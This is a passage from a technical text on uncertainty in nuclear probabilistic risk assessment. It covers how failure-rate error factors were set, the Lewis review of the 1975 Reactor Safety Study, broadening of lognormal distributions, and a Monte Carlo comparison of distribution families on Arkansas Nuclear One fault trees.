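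In *Savannah River Site Generic Data Base Development*, Blanton and Eide (1993) used the same equations for combining failure counts but different rules for difficult cases. Their database, compiled partly from NUCLARR, was for nonreactor nuclear facilities in South Carolina. They assigned an error factor of 10 if they had only one data set, if no source had more than one failure, or if σ² came out negative. They chose 10 because it was about the average of the error factors they had calculated for other components. They capped calculated error factors at 30, then rounded them all to 3, 5, 10 or 30.

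These rules can affect an error factor more than the data do. Gentillon's method gives a single record with 20 failures an error factor of about 1.4, while Blanton and Eide would assign it 10. The larger factor is safer for an analyst at a different plant, because one plant's record cannot show how much plants differ. But the 10 comes from other components and would be the same whether the record contained 2 failures or 200. Blanton and Eide based about three-quarters of their recommended failure rates on actual failures, but even these rates can have assigned error factors.

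### One pump in four tables

The tables can be compared on a basic event they share, the failure of a motor-driven pump to start on demand. The IAEA survey lists a median and error factor from the 1975 study and a mean and error factor from the IREP guide. Blanton and Eide give a mean and error factor for pumps in water systems, and Gentillon gives all the values shown. The missing values are calculated with the lognormal formulas.

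| Table | Median | Mean | Error factor | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 3 | 0.003 |
| IREP guide, 1983 | 0.0011 | 0.0030 | 10 | 0.011 |
| NUCLARR handbook, 1991 | 0.0027 | 0.0041 | 4.5 | 0.012 |
| Savannah River, 1993 | 0.0019 | 0.0030 | 5 | 0.009 |

The medians differ by less than a factor of three, but the 1975 study's 95th percentile is only a quarter to a third of the others. Its median is almost the same as the IREP guide's, but the two estimates appear to differ by a factor of three on the IAEA's graphs because the IAEA plots means and medians together as "centre points". The IAEA justifies this by saying that analysts use either figure in simple calculations. They may do so, but the two estimates for the pump actually differ in the width of the distribution.

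The similar medians also only weakly confirm each other. The IAEA survey lists expert opinion as the source of the IREP entry, and Tomic warned that every source in the IAEA's database not based entirely on operating experience depended to some extent on the 1975 study.

Tables also differ in how they define an error factor. According to the survey, the bounds in its sources are sometimes the 5th and 95th percentiles, sometimes the 10th and 90th, and occasionally a minimum and maximum. Tomic describes the IREP error factors as 10th and 90th percentile bounds. Under that definition, σ for the pump that fails to start is ln(10)/1.282, or 1.80, and a mean of 0.003 implies a median of 0.0006 instead of 0.0011. The published means suggest that the original compilers used the 5th and 95th percentiles, because that definition gives medians close to round numbers. The median is close to 0.001 for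 this pump and close to 0.0001 per hour for the diesel-driven pump that fails while running. An analyst who followed Tomic's description would get about half the first value and a quarter of the second.

Two entries with the same numbers can also describe different failures. The IREP figure covers the pump and its motor but not the control circuits. Another NRC guide, NUREG/CR-4550, gives the same mean of 0.003 and error factor of 10, but includes failures of the command to the pump's circuit breaker. These account for 0.0025 of the total, and the pump itself for 0.0004. An analyst who used the second entry and then added a basic event for the breaker would count most of the failure probability twice. In 2004 the NRC's reactor office asked for more recent figures, and the agency later updated the component data in its own plant models.

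### Error factors from experts

Tomic compiled about 1,000 records from 21 sources for the IAEA, and only about 300 of them had an error factor. Some of the sources had obtained their error factors by asking experts. In April 1982, specialists from the NRC, utilities, national laboratories and consulting firms met in Washington for a two-day workshop. For each type of component failure, they produced a failure rate and an error factor meant to give roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles.

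Another NRC guide, NUREG/CR-2815, then compared these estimates with the IREP values and kept the higher failure rate and the larger error factor, even if one came from the workshop and the other from IREP. It also replaced the lognormal with a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale between the two bounds and zero outside them. The experts had intended about 20% of the probability to lie outside those bounds.

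The workshop and IREP agreed for most components and differed by a factor of three or less for the rest. Tomic gave this agreement little weight as independent evidence, because earlier databases had probably influenced the experts, some of whom may have contributed to those databases. Still, Tomic reported that expert opinion had several times agreed very well with operating experience.

### Human error

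Error factors for human mistakes are harder to calculate from records. A plant may record that a technician left a valve closed, but an analyst can't estimate the probability of that mistake without also knowing how many times technicians reopened the valve correctly.

The NRC's 1983 guide has a separate procedure for human reliability. The analyst visits the plant, talks through the written procedures, and divides each task into steps. The analyst then assigns each step a nominal error probability and adjusts it for conditions that affect performance, for dependence between steps, and for the chance that someone will notice and correct the mistake.

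These adjustments add uncertainty. Suppose a step has a median error probability of 0.003 and an error factor of 3, and the analyst multiplies the probability by 5 to allow for stress. Keeping the error factor at 3 means treating the multiplier as exact. If the multiplier has an independent error factor of 3, the product has an error factor of 4.7.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook of human reliability analysis (NUREG/CR-1278) assigns error factors by rule, based partly on the size of the estimated probability. This makes analyses consistent, and analysts don't have to make a separate judgement for every step. But it also gives every task in a class the same error factor, regardless of how often anyone has observed each one. The evidence on human performance cited in the 1975 study does not solve this problem, because it does not show how wide the distribution should be for a particular task.

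Human-error probabilities can also be so large that much of a lognormal's upper tail lies above 1. Gentillon handled the same problem in equipment data by checking whether at least 95% of each distribution was below 1, and cutting off the upper tail if it was not.

### Tracing an error factor to its origin

An error factor of 10 in these tables could come from a range that the 1975 group rounded to two powers of ten, or from an expert's opinion. In Blanton and Eide's main tables, it could be a calculated value after rounding or the default for sparse data. Those tables print both the same way, so a reader has to check the supporting tables to tell which it is. Gentillon's tables are more helpful because they give the number of records and the sources behind each entry. The IAEA's records include a line for the ultimate source of the data, but it may contain only "expert opinion".

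The origin of an entry's error factor matters most when an analyst uses the entry as a prior and updates it with a plant's own record. An error factor calculated from many plants describes how much their failure rates vary, which the analyst needs to know before seeing another plant's record. A default error factor contains no such information about the component but affects the posterior just as strongly, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with a smaller and a larger error factor to see whether the answer depends on it.

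## Whether the 1975 ranges were wide enough

Analysts who took failure rates from the Reactor Safety Study, or from later tables that drew on it, also adopted the study group's judgement of how uncertain those rates were. Critics soon argued that the group had been overconfident. Some analysts responded by widening the published ranges with a fixed rule that nearly squares an error factor and can raise the mean far more than the median.

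### What the Lewis report found

In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group, chaired by Harold Lewis of the University of California, that included earlier critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the fault-tree and event-tree method sound. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he had no reason to think the study group had misjudged the risk of an accident in either direction, only that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. He thought Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the study, agreed.

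The study group had put the uncertainty in its final accident probability at a factor of 5. Lewis and colleagues thought this too small but did not have time to work out a better figure. They also did not calculate how wide the range for any particular pump or valve should have been.

Several of their reasons concerned uncertainties that a component's range would not include. The study group had analysed only two reactors in detail, then applied the results to 98 others without estimating the uncertainty this added. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues, 1977) reports that the draft gave the two reactors core melt probabilities of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. These are close, but two reactors are very weak evidence about the spread among a hundred. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that reduced the calculated probability of one type of core melt tenfold,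 and many other reactors lacked this device in 1975. The study group had also left some uncertainties out of the final calculation, including some about how the containment would fail.

Lewis and colleagues were less concerned about the lognormal distribution. Some of the data did not look lognormal, and in some plots all the points lay on one side of the fitted curve, but they judged that the fits they had seen were unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three. They objected more strongly when the study group derived a whole distribution from a few points without carrying the resulting uncertainty through the calculation.

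Lewis and colleagues found a clear case of overly narrow expert opinion in the estimates of radiation's effects on health. The specialists who advised the study did not represent the full range of scholarly views, so the study group stated a narrower uncertainty than it otherwise would have. For cancers caused by low dose rates, Lewis and colleagues thought an upper limit about five times the study's values, and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most of the disagreement among biologists. Even if each specialist had given an honest range, the combined range would still have been too narrow, because people with other views had not taken part.

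### Failures that happen together

The review group's harshest criticism was of the study's treatment of dependent failures, which placed the median halfway between two limits on a logarithmic scale. In one calculation, the study group wanted the probability that three adjacent control rods would fail to enter a boiling-water reactor. It put the failure probability of a single rod at 10⁻⁴. If the rods failed independently, the probability for all three would be (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². For the upper limit, the group assumed that whenever one rod failed, there was a 1% chance that all of them would, which gives 10⁻⁶. The estimate was therefore

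√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower limit absurdly low and saw no reason to treat the two limits as equally far from the true value. The choice of distribution made little difference for most of the failure data, but here a normal distribution instead of a lognormal would have put the midpoint at about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher.

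They preferred to report bounds, without a single best value, when data were this scarce. They also pointed to a better analysis by NRC staff, who had counted one failure of a complete shutdown system in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience. A test at a German reactor had found the system inoperable. Assuming monthly tests, such a fault would last two weeks on average before someone discovered it. The chance of finding the system inoperable when it was needed was therefore

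(1/659 per year) × (2/52 years) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵,

four to five times the study's estimate. A single failure is weak evidence, however. The usual 90% confidence interval for a rate based on one event runs from about a twentieth of the observed value to nearly five times it, and the study's estimate lies inside that interval.

The fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had also disabled systems that were supposed to be independent. The last four pressure relief valves failed after five and a half hours, when the reservoir of compressed air they all depended on ran out. The study group estimated the probability that they would have failed sooner at 63%, by assuming that the time to failure followed an exponential distribution with a mean of five and a half hours. Lewis and colleagues compared this to observing that a car went 250 miles on a tank of petrol and concluding that it had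 roughly one chance in seven of going 500 on the next. A wider distribution for each valve would not have corrected the mistake, because the shared air supply determined when all four failed.

The nuclear industry agreed with the study's critics about part of this problem. Erdmann and colleagues, of the consulting firm Science Applications, wrote for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US electricity utilities. They generally defended the study's conclusions, but they found that the study group had no systematic procedure for identifying common-mode failures and had done little to test how its results changed with important inputs.

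### How the draft's error bands fared

About 90 organisations and individuals sent the study group some 1,800 pages of comments on its 1974 draft. In its reply, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that all but one of the final report's predicted consequences were within a factor of three of the draft values, which was the width of the draft's error bands. But the same passage lists four increases of more than a factor of three: late cancers, the area from which people would have to move, early illnesses (sixfold) and the land needing decontamination (fivefold).

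This is an unusually direct test of an uncertainty range, because the study group estimated the same quantities twice, little more than a year apart. The draft's error about radioactive caesium contributed to three of the four misses, so they were not independent. A reader of the draft had no way to know about that error and would have had too much confidence in all four figures, even if one holds that error bands are not supposed to cover mistakes. All four estimates were too low, so the draft needed higher central estimates as well as wider bands.

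The comments also led the study group to add large electrical fires, such as the one at Browns Ferry, to its accident calculations. It found that this made no significant difference to its results. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes or accidents started by people contributed so little. They disagreed among themselves about what else might be missing. Since 1975, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the total risk, and some members expected any omission to increase it by a small multiple at most. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could analyse such a complex system well enough to show that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

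### The NRC's response in 1979

The Commission accepted the findings in a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable. Its 1975 press release had claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. A tenfold error would still leave them about 1,000 times less likely, but nobody could say how large the error might be.

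The Commission restricted how its staff could use the study's numbers rather than telling them to widen the ranges. Staff could compare accident sequences or alternative designs if they took account of the criticisms, but they could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision. They could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or justify a cautious estimate. These restrictions make sense if the missing uncertainty is mainly in the model. If the same omission affects two designs, it may largely cancel out when an analyst compares them, but it remains in the estimate for either one alone.

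The Commission still supported wider use of risk assessment. Other analysts needed absolute numbers for the plants they were assessing, so they had to decide for themselves what to do with the published ranges.

### Comparisons with later experience

Industry reviewers thought the Lewis report had exaggerated how far the 1975 study understated its error bounds. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology* that compared the study's predictions with reactor experience, cited an EPRI report's conclusion that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. Yet EPRI's own contractor, Science Applications, Inc., had estimated in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its 90% error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The contractor said the study might instead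 have been too optimistic, but by less than a factor of 4.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which melted about half of a reactor's core, is relevant to both claims. At the study's estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in the 659 reactor-years counted by the NRC staff was about 3%. At the upper end of the stated uncertainty, which was five times that estimate, the chance was 15%. A lognormal distribution with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 5 has a mean of 8 × 10⁻⁵. If that mean were 12 times too high, the chance would have been about 0.4%. The accident is therefore evidence against an overestimate that large, but it does not show that the upper bound was too low.

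The accident also may not count as the event the study group had predicted. Erdmann and colleagues had criticised the study for having no category for a partly melted core. And a single accident cannot show which of the many component ranges behind the prediction were too narrow.

Component data allow a closer comparison. The study's 90% range for a motor-driven pump failing to start is 0.0003 to 0.003 per demand, which should leave 5% of the probability on each side. In the distribution Gentillon published in 1991, about 45% of the probability lies above that range and less than 1% below it. In Blanton and Eide's 1993 distribution, about 31% lies above it and 3% below.

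For this pump, the 1975 range looks too low as well as too narrow. But the later compilers measured something slightly different. Blanton and Eide's figures were for nonreactor facilities, and tables can differ in which faults they count. The later figures are also distributions fitted to records, not directly observed failure probabilities. One pump is not enough to tell whether the study's ranges were generally too narrow, but it shows how an analyst could mistake an error in the median for an error in the width.

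### Treating the 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th

The usual remedy was to keep both ends of the published range but assume that they enclosed less of the probability. An analyst treated the published 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th, so that 40% of the probability lay outside the range instead of 10%. In a normal distribution, the 80th percentile is 0.842 standard deviations above the mean. The new σ is therefore ln(EF)/0.842, and the new error factor is

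EF′ = exp(1.645σ) = EF^(1.645/0.842) ≈ EF^1.95.

A published error factor of 10 gives σ = 2.74 and a new error factor of 90. The mean rises from 2.7 times the median to exp(2.74²/2), or about 42, times the median. The table also shows a milder version, in which the ends of the published range become the 12th and 88th percentiles.

| Published error factor | Mean ÷ median as published | Error factor, 12th–88th | Mean ÷ median, 12th–88th | Error factor, 20th–80th | Mean ÷ median, 20th–80th |
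|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 25 | 6.8 | 90 | 42 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 117 | 66 | 770 | 3,500 |

The rule has a modest effect on narrow ranges and an extreme one on wide ranges. When the published error factor is above about 16, the mean of the broadened distribution is higher than its 95th percentile.

The study gave emergency diesel generators an error factor of 10. Broadening that range raises their mean failure rate from one failure in five days of running to one in about eight hours. The people who set the published range knew something about diesel generators and would probably have rejected the higher rate.

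For the motor-driven pump, the rule raises the 95th percentile from 0.003 to about 0.009, close to the later values of 0.009 and 0.012. The milder version raises it only to 0.005. But both versions also lower the 5th percentile, which is higher in the later tables than in the 1975 study. Raising the median would have fitted the later figures better.

### Martz's objection and the case for broadening

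By 1984 analysts had used broadened versions of the study's distributions in several risk assessments of nuclear plants. Martz (1984), in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, reported that they were trying to compensate for problems such as "overvaluation bias" in the expert estimates behind the distributions. He proposed estimating the necessary width from the data instead. His method was a form of empirical Bayes, in which an analyst estimates a distribution from the spread of results across many sources. It estimates how much experts' estimates of failure rates differ from one another while allowing for such biases. Under certain conditions, the resulting distribution also describes how the failure rate varies across a population of components.

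In one case, the popular method produced a curve more than a hundred times as broad as Martz's. In another, Martz could justify increasing the probability beyond each end of the study's range from 5% to at most 12%, whereas he gave 20% as the figure recommended in the popular method. For a published error factor of 10, the mean is 6.8 times the median if that probability is 12%, and 42 times the median if it is 20%.

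George Apostolakis returned to the subject in the same journal a year later with *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?* (1985). The case for broadening depends largely on the answer to that question. Treating the published ends as the 20th and 80th percentiles implies that about 40% of true failure rates lie outside ranges that should miss only 10%. Martz's figure of 12% in each tail implies that 24% do.

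The figure of 40% is not too high for ranges that come straight from experts. Britton and colleagues warned that experts asked for 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give the 25th and 75th, which would leave half of the true values outside the range. But experts are more overconfident about some things than others. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the final odds in horse races, which are also subjective probabilities, agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. Bettors and handicappers see the outcome of thousands of races. An engineer who estimates how often a reactor's pressure vessel will burst has no outcomes to learn from, and Lewis and colleagues said that subjective estimates of this failure needed extra caution. A single rule for all components does not account for this difference, because it widens the range for a common pump by the same proportion on the logarithmic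 scale as the range for a vessel that has never burst.

The study group drew the 1975 ranges around values from many sources and meant them to cover differences between plants as well as its own uncertainty. An analyst who widens them because experts are overconfident may therefore count some of the same uncertainty twice. If the distribution is supposed to describe how failure rates vary between plants, widening it also implies that some plants have extremely good or extremely bad components, which records from those plants could contradict.

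Analysts may broaden a range to be cautious, which raises the mean failure rate when a component has no record of its own but can lower the estimate once they use the distribution as a prior and update it with such a record. For the earlier example of a pump with a median failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and an error factor of 10, broadening raises the mean from 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the pump then runs for 100,000 hours without failing, the posterior mean is 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ with the original prior and 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ with the broadened one. The failure-free record rules out the high rates that had raised the broadened mean, but it does little to rule out the very low rates that broadening had also made more probable.

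## Arkansas Nuclear One: a test of whether the choice of distribution matters

Analysts who broadened the 1975 ranges changed the width of each lognormal distribution but kept its shape. The study group had argued that the shape made little difference to its results. In 1983 Martz and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested this claim using the fault trees of a working reactor. They found that most skewed distributions produced similar results over the 90% range but quite different ones in the extreme tails.

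### Twelve fault trees and seven families

Martz and colleagues took 12 fault trees from a PRA of Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1, a pressurised-water reactor. Sandia National Laboratories had recently completed the PRA for the NRC's Interim Reliability Evaluation Program. The trees covered front-line safety systems, such as the pumps that inject cooling water after a pipe breaks, and ranged from 13 to 259 basic events. Earlier comparisons of this kind had used fairly small trees, and Martz and colleagues doubted that the conclusions from those comparisons applied to real safety systems.

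Sandia had given each basic event a median probability and an error factor. The hardware failure rates came mainly from a modified version of the 1975 study's data, with some from the plant's logs, which also supplied the frequencies of tests and maintenance. The human-error rates came from specialists and sources such as a draft of Swain and Guttmann's handbook. The error factors were 3 or 10, and most were 3. In the tree for the high-pressure injection system, 63 of the 69 basic events had an error factor of 3. The results therefore apply best to moderately uncertain inputs.

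Martz and colleagues replaced each lognormal distribution with distributions from six other families, each with the same 5th and 95th percentiles as the original. The normal and the uniform are symmetric. The gamma and log-gamma are skewed to the right, and are almost identical when probabilities are small. The log-uniform is flat on a logarithmic scale between two limits. The logarithm of a log-Cauchy variable follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with extremely thick tails.

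They fixed the 5th and 95th percentiles because analysts often report uncertainty as a 90% range. The families therefore agree at those two percentiles and can differ only between and beyond them. For an input with an error factor of 3, the 99th percentile is 3.3 times the lognormal's median if the distribution is log-uniform, 4.1 times if gamma, 4.7 times if lognormal, and about 250 times if log-Cauchy.

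### How Monte Carlo propagation works

To explain the method, Martz and colleagues borrowed a small example from a textbook by Henley and Kumamoto. Three monitors watch a reactor, which shuts down if any two of them detect a problem. It shuts down unnecessarily if any two give a false signal. If the monitors give false signals with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability of an unnecessary shutdown is

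P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

Suppose each probability has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 3. A trial has four steps.

1. The computer draws a random percentile for each monitor, such as the 20th, the 50th and the 90th.
2. It looks up the probability at each percentile. Here these are 0.00057, 0.00100 and 0.00235.
3. It puts the three values into the equation, which gives P = 4.3 × 10⁻⁶.
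4. It stores the result and starts again with new percentiles.

After 10,000 trials, the computer sorts the results. The 500th smallest estimates the 5th percentile of P, the 5,000th estimates the median, and the 9,500th estimates the 95th percentile. The average of all the results estimates the mean.

The draws should not always be independent. If the three monitors are the same model and the analyst took their failure probability from the same entry in a table, an error in that entry affects all three. Martz and colleagues put such basic events in a "coupling group" and, in each trial, used the same percentile for every member. If the percentile is the 90th, all three monitors have a failure probability of 0.00235, and P is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, about four times the result of the trial above. Coupling was common in the Arkansas trees, and the 69 basic events in the high-pressure injection tree belonged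 to only 12 groups.

Estimating the tails of a distribution takes more trials than estimating the middle. For the largest tree with lognormal inputs, the median system failure probability was 0.135 with 1,000 trials and 0.137 with 10,000. The estimate of the 99th percentile rose from 0.43 to 0.51, and its 95% confidence interval narrowed from 0.40 to 0.72 down to 0.49 to 0.59.

Martz and colleagues used the runs of 10,000 trials as the standard for judging methods that need less computation. Simulation with 1,000 trials was generally the best of these. In the method of moments, the analyst calculates an approximate mean and variance for the system and then assumes a shape for its distribution. This method also did well with a lognormal or gamma shape, but it did worse with a normal or uniform one, especially for the 1st and 99th percentiles. Chebyshev's inequality requires no assumed shape,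 but it gave ranges too wide to be useful. Another method replaces each input's distribution with a few separate values and works through every combination. With five values per input, nine inputs already produce about two million combinations.

*Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bohn, Wheeler and Parry, 1988) recommended Latin hypercube sampling for a study of the LaSalle nuclear plant. For a run of 1,000 trials, this method divides each input's distribution into 1,000 intervals of equal probability and draws one value from each, so the run always includes some values from the tails. The NRC's technical reference for its own risk software, *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE)* (2008), covers both simple Monte Carlo and Latin hypercube sampling.

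### How far the system results moved

Martz and colleagues plotted the differences between families, but some of their tables allow a numerical estimate. They looked for a single calculation that could replace the simulation. For each family, they found the percentile at which to set every input so that the fault tree's equation gives a chosen percentile of the system's failure probability. With lognormal inputs, setting them all at their 63rd percentile gave roughly the system's median, the 35th gave the system's 5th percentile, and the 90th gave its 95th. These figures are medians over the 12 trees, because the required percentile varied between trees.

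The table below converts these percentiles into multiples of the lognormal's median for an input with an error factor of 3.

| Input family | For the system's 5th percentile | For its median | For its 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| Log-uniform | 0.76 | 1.34 | 2.2 |
| Gamma | 0.88 | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Uniform | 1.04 | 1.67 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 1.22 | 1.73 | 2.3 |
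| Log-Cauchy | 0.80 | 1.09 | 3.0 |

If a system fails whenever any one of its components fails, its failure probability is roughly proportional to these values. Changing the inputs from lognormal to gamma then raises the system's median by about 10%, and changing them to uniform raises it by about a third. If two components must fail together, the increases are about 20% and 80%. The system's 95th percentile barely changes in either case, unless the inputs are log-Cauchy.

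Martz and colleagues described the same pattern. Gamma, log-gamma, lognormal and log-uniform inputs gave quite similar distributions for the system, with virtually the same 5th and 95th percentiles. Normal and uniform inputs moved the system's distribution towards higher failure probabilities and made it narrower and more symmetric. This is because the median of a symmetric distribution is halfway between its 5th and 95th percentiles on an ordinary scale. For an error factor of 3, that is 1.67 times the lognormal's median.

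The 1975 study group wanted results accurate to an order of magnitude, and by that standard even the change from lognormal to uniform is small. But most of the Arkansas inputs had narrow ranges, and distribution families differ more when the ranges are wide. With the same 5th and 95th percentiles, a uniform distribution has a mean 1.3 times that of a lognormal if the error factor is 3, and 1.9 times if it is 10.

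### Where the families disagreed

The lognormal gave the system's failure probability a heavier right tail than the gamma, log-gamma, log-uniform, normal or uniform distribution did. The 99th percentile was generally much higher with the lognormal, but the 95th was about the same as with the other skewed families. In the high-pressure injection tree, the median failure probability was 0.0067, the 95th percentile was 0.030 and the 99th was 0.073. An analyst who looks only at a 90% range would therefore miss the effect of the choice of family on the top few per cent of the distribution.

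The log-Cauchy's tail was even more extreme, and the distribution has no finite mean unless the analyst cuts off its upper tail. Martz and colleagues cut off every distribution at 1 by discarding any trial in which an input exceeded 1. This removed many values for the lognormal and especially for the log-Cauchy, so the comparison left out some of the values on which the families differ most.

Cutting off one input could also affect others. Suppose an input in a coupling group exceeds 1 above its 97th percentile. Every trial with a higher percentile is discarded, so the other members of the group never take values above their own 97th percentiles, even if those values are possible.

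When Martz and colleagues matched the 5th and 95th percentiles of the inputs to the high-pressure injection tree, lognormal inputs gave lower system failure probabilities than gamma inputs. When they matched the median and 95th percentile instead, gamma inputs gave the lower probabilities. The order reversed because the gamma distribution fitted to each input depends on which percentiles are matched. For an input with an error factor of 3, the lognormal's mean is 1.25 times its median. The gamma's mean is 1.38 times the lognormal's median if the 5th and 95th percentiles are matched, but only 1.22 times if the median and 95th percentile are matched. The second match also lowers the gamma's 5th percentile from a third of the lognormal's median to about a fifth.

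Martz and colleagues concluded that no distribution family was best for every purpose. The choice depends on what the analyst knows about each input and wants to learn about the system. An engineer who has supplied a low and a high value has reason to match them to the distribution's 5th and 95th percentiles, while one who has supplied a best estimate and a pessimistic value has better reason to match them to the median and the 95th.

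The lognormal did have the practical advantage of being faster to compute. For the largest tree, 10,000 trials took about two and a half minutes with lognormal inputs and about an hour with gamma inputs, though Martz and colleagues gave these times only to within a factor of two. They attributed the delay to coupling, which required the computer to find the gamma value at a given percentile by a slow numerical procedure. Speed was a sensible reason for an analyst in 1983 to prefer the lognormal, but it isn't evidence that failure rates are lognormally distributed.

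### Why the shape made so little difference

The agreement arises partly because fault trees multiply the probabilities of components that must fail together. A product of independent lognormals is lognormal. If the inputs belong to another family, the logarithm of their product is a sum of independent quantities. A sum of several such quantities tends to look normal whatever their individual shapes, so the product tends to look lognormal. As more probabilities are multiplied, the results from different families become similar near the middle of the distribution much sooner than in the tails.

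When any one of several failures is enough to make a system fail, their probabilities add. In the smallest Arkansas fault tree, for the system that carries heat from the reactor to the turbine during normal operation, one event makes up most of the sum. Its median probability is 0.061, while the medians of the other 12 basic events add up to less than 0.002. The system's distribution is therefore almost the same as that event's, so changing the distribution family the analyst chose for the event changes the system's distribution in nearly the same way.

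The largest tree has many terms of similar size, so high values for some coupling groups partly cancel low values for others. The system's 90% range runs from 0.080 to 0.293, which corresponds to an error factor of only 1.9, although every input has an error factor of at least 3. In a tree like this, the system's median and 90% range depend mainly on the average size of the inputs and less on the shape of each input's distribution.

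Neither case gives an exactly lognormal result. In the high-pressure injection tree, the 95th percentile is 4.4 times the median, and the median is 2.9 times the 5th percentile. These ratios would be equal for a lognormal, so no single error factor describes this system accurately.

### Two components with one uncertain failure probability

The choice of distribution family matters most when redundant components share an uncertain failure probability, as the members of a coupling group do. This dependence is called the state-of-knowledge correlation, and Bohn and colleagues credit Apostolakis and Kaplan with pointing out that analysts must account for it.

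Suppose two valves of the same type protect a system. Let p be the unknown probability that a valve of this type fails, with median m. Given p, the valves fail independently, so the probability that both fail is p². If p is lognormal, then

mean of p² = m² × exp(2σ²).

Dividing this by the square of the mean of p, which is m² × exp(σ²), gives exp(σ²). An analyst who multiplies the two mean probabilities, or who draws separate values for the two valves, underestimates the mean by a factor of exp(σ²). For three valves, the factor is exp(3σ²).

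A gamma distribution with shape α gives a factor of 1 + 1/α for two valves and (α + 1)(α + 2)/α² for three. The table uses α = 0.5, as the NRC's 2003 handbook does for some of its deliberately diffuse priors.

| Distribution of the shared probability | Factor for two components | Factor for three components |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, error factor 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Lognormal, error factor 10 | 7.1 | 357 |
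| Lognormal, error factor 30 | 72 | about 370,000 |
| Gamma, shape 0.5 | 3 | 15 |

The 95th percentile of this gamma distribution is 8.4 times its median, so above the median it is nearly as wide as a lognormal with an error factor of 10. Yet the mean probability that three components all fail is 15 times the cube of one component's mean failure probability with the gamma, and 357 times with the lognormal. If one component's mean failure probability is 0.001, the mean probability that all three fail is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ with the gamma and 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ with the lognormal.

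The difference comes from parts of the distribution where analysts have almost no evidence. With a lognormal and an error factor of 10, half of the mean of p² comes from values of p above the 99.7th percentile, and half of the mean of p³ comes from the highest 1 in 75,000 values. A simulation with 10,000 trials will usually contain no value that high, so it will usually underestimate the mean for three components even if the analyst has coupled the components correctly. With the gamma distribution, half of the mean of p³ comes from the highest 1.2% of values, and a simulation of that size will include about 120 of them.

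Some of these lognormal values are also impossible, because they are probabilities above 1. The Arkansas PRA gave each of the plant's two emergency diesel generators a median failure probability of 0.033 and an error factor of 10, and put them in the same coupling group, so they share one uncertain failure probability, p. Values of p above 1 have only a 0.7% chance under this distribution, but they contribute about 64% of the mean of p². If the analyst discards them, as Martz and colleagues did, sharing p multiplies the mean probability that both generators fail by about 3.5 instead of 7.1.

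An analyst can check for this without running a simulation. Since p cannot exceed 1, the mean of p² cannot exceed the mean of p, so the factor for two components cannot exceed 1 divided by the mean of p. For a component with a mean failure probability of 0.05, the limit is 20. A lognormal with an error factor of 30 gives 72, so it cannot describe the component.

### Whether similar components share a failure probability

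Wilson and Hunt (2000), of the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, objected to the usual practice of treating components' failure rates as correlated when they come from the same distribution. They argued that this gives an overly conservative answer, and that treating the rates as uncorrelated gives a more realistic one that is still on the high side.

Whether they are right depends on what the distribution describes. If it describes real variation between individual valves, some well made and some badly made, then two valves in the same system are separate draws, and the analyst should multiply the means. If it describes uncertainty about a rate that all valves of this type share, the analyst should use one value for both. The 1975 ranges combined variability with state-of-knowledge uncertainty, so neither treatment is exactly right for them. Differences between plants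 are also real variability, but two valves at one plant have the same maintenance crew and the same water, so a plant with one bad valve may well have two.

Bohn and colleagues noted that their sampling software allowed any degree of correlation, but recommended full correlation for components in the same generic category with the same failure mode. Even a partial correlation can have a large effect. If the logarithms of two lognormal failure probabilities have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the mean of the product of the probabilities is exp(ρσ²) times the product of their means. With an error factor of 10 and a correlation of one half, this multiplier is 2.7, compared with 1 for independent valves and 7.1 for a fully shared probability. Full correlation is the cautious choice, and it raises the estimate only slightly when the distributions are narrow. When they are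 wide, an analyst needs a reason to believe that the components really share a rate before assuming full correlation.

### The effect in a whole plant

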